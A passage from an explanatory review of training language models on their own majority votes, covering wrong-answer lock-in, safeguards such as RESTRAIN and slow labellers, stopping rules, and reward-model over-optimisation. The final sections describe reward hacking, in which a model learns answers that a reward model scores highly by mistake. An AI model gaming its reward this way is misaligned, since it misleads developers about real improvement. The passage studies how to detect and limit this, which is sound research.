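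Their full method measures these connections before training and then simulates the votes. They tested it on two Qwen models and one Llama model, with 500 ten-option multiple-choice questions per model. In the main experiments, they trained on one question at a time until an option reached 95%. Among 1,792 questions that reached this level and then stayed in training, no other option overtook the leading one.

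The forecasts were finalized before any training run. They were clearly better than those of a logistic regression fitted to the actual outcomes, by 0.057 to 0.084 on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the result. The forecasts scored between about 0.12 and 0.16 in these tests, while always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The probabilities were not well calibrated, though, so they are better for ranking questions by risk than for stating the exact risk.

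The forecasts predict which answer will win but don't measure whether it is correct. The experiments also cover only single-letter answers, without written reasoning. It is unclear how well the method would handle solutions to a maths problem that reach the same answer by different routes.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on majority votes can correct a wrong majority on problems outside the training set, so it does more than amplify each question's most common answer. Wilson and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base started with a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the problems that started with a correct majority lost it.

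Their explanation is that each update combines many questions. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from other questions, many of which had correct labels. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions that could be analysed. According to a first-order estimate, the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those 76.

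This works if the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the update from known answers and a part at right angles to it. The relative size of the second part, $R_\perp$, satisfies

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions have wrong majorities. $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct updates, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely each group agrees in direction. For illustration, suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the errors are as large as the correct updates, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to one of the measured values. Assuming that the errors don't also shrink the useful part of the update, its direction is off by the following angle:

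| Errors | 256 questions | 25,600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) | 13° | 1° |
| Shared ($\rho_e = 0.1$) | 33° | 34° |

The majority-vote errors that Wilson and colleagues measured resemble those in the first row. Across five models, they could not distinguish the estimated direction of the average majority-vote update from that of the update based on known answers.

Even so, after 20 steps, training on known answers had raised single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for training on majority votes. The gap was larger when the trained models voted over 64 answers, with accuracy rising from 74.7% to 84.5% after training on known answers but only to 77.2% after training on majority votes. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

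A small difference at each step can add up over a training run. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than they would have if their directions had been random. Doubling the number of questions per step didn't close the gap with training on known answers, so Wilson and colleagues conclude that something other than the error in each update must explain the gap.

### When the two accounts agree

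The two accounts describe different training conditions. The collapse proposition considers a single question, and Hwang and colleagues mostly trained on one question repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step from a pool of 29,000, so their full run of 26 steps needed 6,656 questions and could use each one at most once. If no question repeats, a wrong vote has little chance to be reinforced, because the model doesn't vote on that question again.

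Rahman and colleagues' runs fall between these extremes. With their standard batch of 64 questions, 500 steps would go through the 1,024 problems about 31 times, so a wrong majority answer could grow stronger on each pass. Repetition may not be the only reason for the collapse, because the studies also differ in their models and subjects. But Wilson and colleagues' theory and the lock-in experiments both give reason to expect that it matters.

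Training on several questions at once doesn't always prevent errors from being reinforced. In sets of 64 questions that Hwang and colleagues trained together, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without shared training. The questions the model settled early pushed it towards particular answers on the others. Shared training lets correct labels repair a wrong one, but it can also spread a mistake, especially when the set is small and the questions are similar.

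Majority votes therefore seem most useful when training is short and covers many varied questions, and when the model's mistakes are specific to each question. They become risky when the model sees the same questions repeatedly or has a misconception that affects many of them.

An experiment with fixed wrong labels is more relevant to ICM. Rahman and colleagues replaced some known answers with the model's own most common wrong answer before training. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong. So did a Qwen model on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data. On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing the labels.

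Keeping the labels fixed removes the feedback loop, but a model can still learn any mistakes in them, and ICM's mistakes may be more closely related to one another than those in this experiment. Researchers could check this on a benchmark with known answers by testing whether the updates from ICM's wrong labels point in a shared direction.

### Safeguards during training

Giving some credit to less common answers can slow lock-in. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) weights each answer by its share of the votes instead of rewarding only the most common one. It also penalizes every response to a question if no answer gets enough votes, and gives less weight to questions on which the model is inconsistent. Yu and colleagues report results close to those of training on known answers, without using any.

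The earlier example illustrates the first part. Suppose each answer's reward equals its probability, so the three answers get 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first update then widens the gap between the leading wrong answer and the right one by 0.02 instead of 0.38. The wrong answer still becomes more likely, but training on other questions has much more time to correct the error.

The disadvantage is that the reward now favours common answers on every question, including those where the majority is right. Wilson and colleagues tested a related reward that picks one response at random and rewards every response with the same answer. Its average update scored 0.961 for agreement with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.997 for ordinary majority votes. Softer votes may therefore be safer on repeated questions but slightly less accurate on new ones.

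Penalizing weak majorities helps when disagreement is a sign of error, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes consistently. In the worked example, a rule requiring half of the votes would reject the wrong answer at the start but accept it after two updates. The threshold has to take effect before training reinforces the wrong answer, and choosing a good threshold may require some known answers, as Prasad and colleagues' experiments showed.

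Another safeguard is to let a fixed copy of the model provide the labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept training stable, but it also makes updates smaller and slightly less accurate, as Wilson and colleagues measured with old labels. An optimiser that adapts its step size can largely compensate for the smaller size if the reduction stays roughly constant.

One compromise is a labeller that changes slowly, as in ConsistRM, which combines a model's current verdicts with its earlier ones. ConsistRM did better than ordinary majority votes, but its bonus for consistent critiques may explain part of the gain. Averaging over time filters out brief fluctuations but not errors that were there from the beginning.

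Zhang and colleagues look for errors in the reasoning instead of relying only on the final vote. At intermediate points in each solution, they measure how likely the model finds each final answer that its solutions reached. A solution gets a high reward if its own answer is the most likely at most of these points and no other answer is more likely late in the solution. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, the solution's own answer was the most likely at 82% of the points in correct solutions and 24% of those in incorrect ones.

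The effect on final accuracy was much smaller. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500 with this reward, 67.8% with majority votes and 67.4% with GRPO on known answers. The lead over majority votes is two problems. Zhang and colleagues also report that their reward stayed accurate for longer during training, which is a better argument for it than the accuracy gain. But a model that strongly favours a wrong answer from the first line would still get a high reward.

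Preparing the model before reinforcement learning can also help. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on written-out reasoning and found that it could then improve with majority votes. Continued pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the effect. They kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so the preparation itself relies on known answers. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning didn't work, even after the same continued pretraining.

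### Knowing when to stop

Without labels, developers can't measure accuracy, so they can't stop training when it begins to fall. They can track how often the model's answers to the same question agree, but rising agreement isn't always a bad sign. In Wilson and colleagues' run on known answers, the average share of votes for the most common answer rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps. That answer was correct on 34% of questions in the first step and 37% in the last. A rule that stopped training whenever agreement rose would have stopped this run too.

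A sudden jump in the majority-vote reward may be more informative. Rahman and colleagues saw such spikes followed by falling performance. They also define a saturation point, the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. Finding this point requires no labels beyond those used for the reward. But the maximum is known only after the run ends, so the saturation point can identify the right place to stop only in hindsight. A practical version would have to stop after the reward had failed to rise for a set number of steps, and could easily stop too early or too late.

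Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) monitor individual questions during training. Hwang and colleagues report that Lin and Kuai's method uses how often the model's answers to a question change to detect a period when only a minority are still correct. After that period, a wrong majority is almost impossible to reverse. Hwang and colleagues' own forecasts could be used to identify uncertain questions before training begins and direct a small number of human labels to them.

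This would help with questions that could go either way, but it would miss questions where the model already strongly favours a wrong answer, since they look settled. To find those, people would still need to check a random sample of answers.

### Reward models can mislead training too

Tuning on human labels can also raise a model's score without improving its answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model towards answers that score highly, including those that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

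Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller ones on its judgements, and then optimised responses against the smaller models. This allowed them to track the "true" reward cheaply. It rose at first, then fell, while the smaller model's score kept improving. When they generated many responses and picked the one with the highest score, the gain in true reward roughly followed

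$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ is the rate at which exploiting mistakes cancels out that improvement. These constants are separate from those in ICM's score and in DPO. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, for example, the gain would peak at a distance of 5 and disappear by 10. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

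Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. These remedies resemble those for majority votes, since they either improve the signal or limit how much the model can change in response to it.

The two kinds of training fail in different ways, however. A fixed reward model's mistakes stay the same while the language model learns to exploit them, but when majority votes are retaken during training, the language model's own mistakes become part of the signal. A reward model's bias, such as one toward long responses, can also affect every question at once, whereas wrong votes on different questions often have unrelated effects. This may be why Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes came slightly closer to the correct update than an off-the-shelf reward model did.

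A reward model trained on ICM's labels has the same weakness as one trained on human labels, since both stay fixed while the language model is trained to get high scores. Developers who use human labels can ask people to compare the model's newest responses, check whether they have really improved, and retrain the reward model on the results. ICM can also label the new responses, but if its labels reflect the same mistaken standard as before, they will confirm the high scores.
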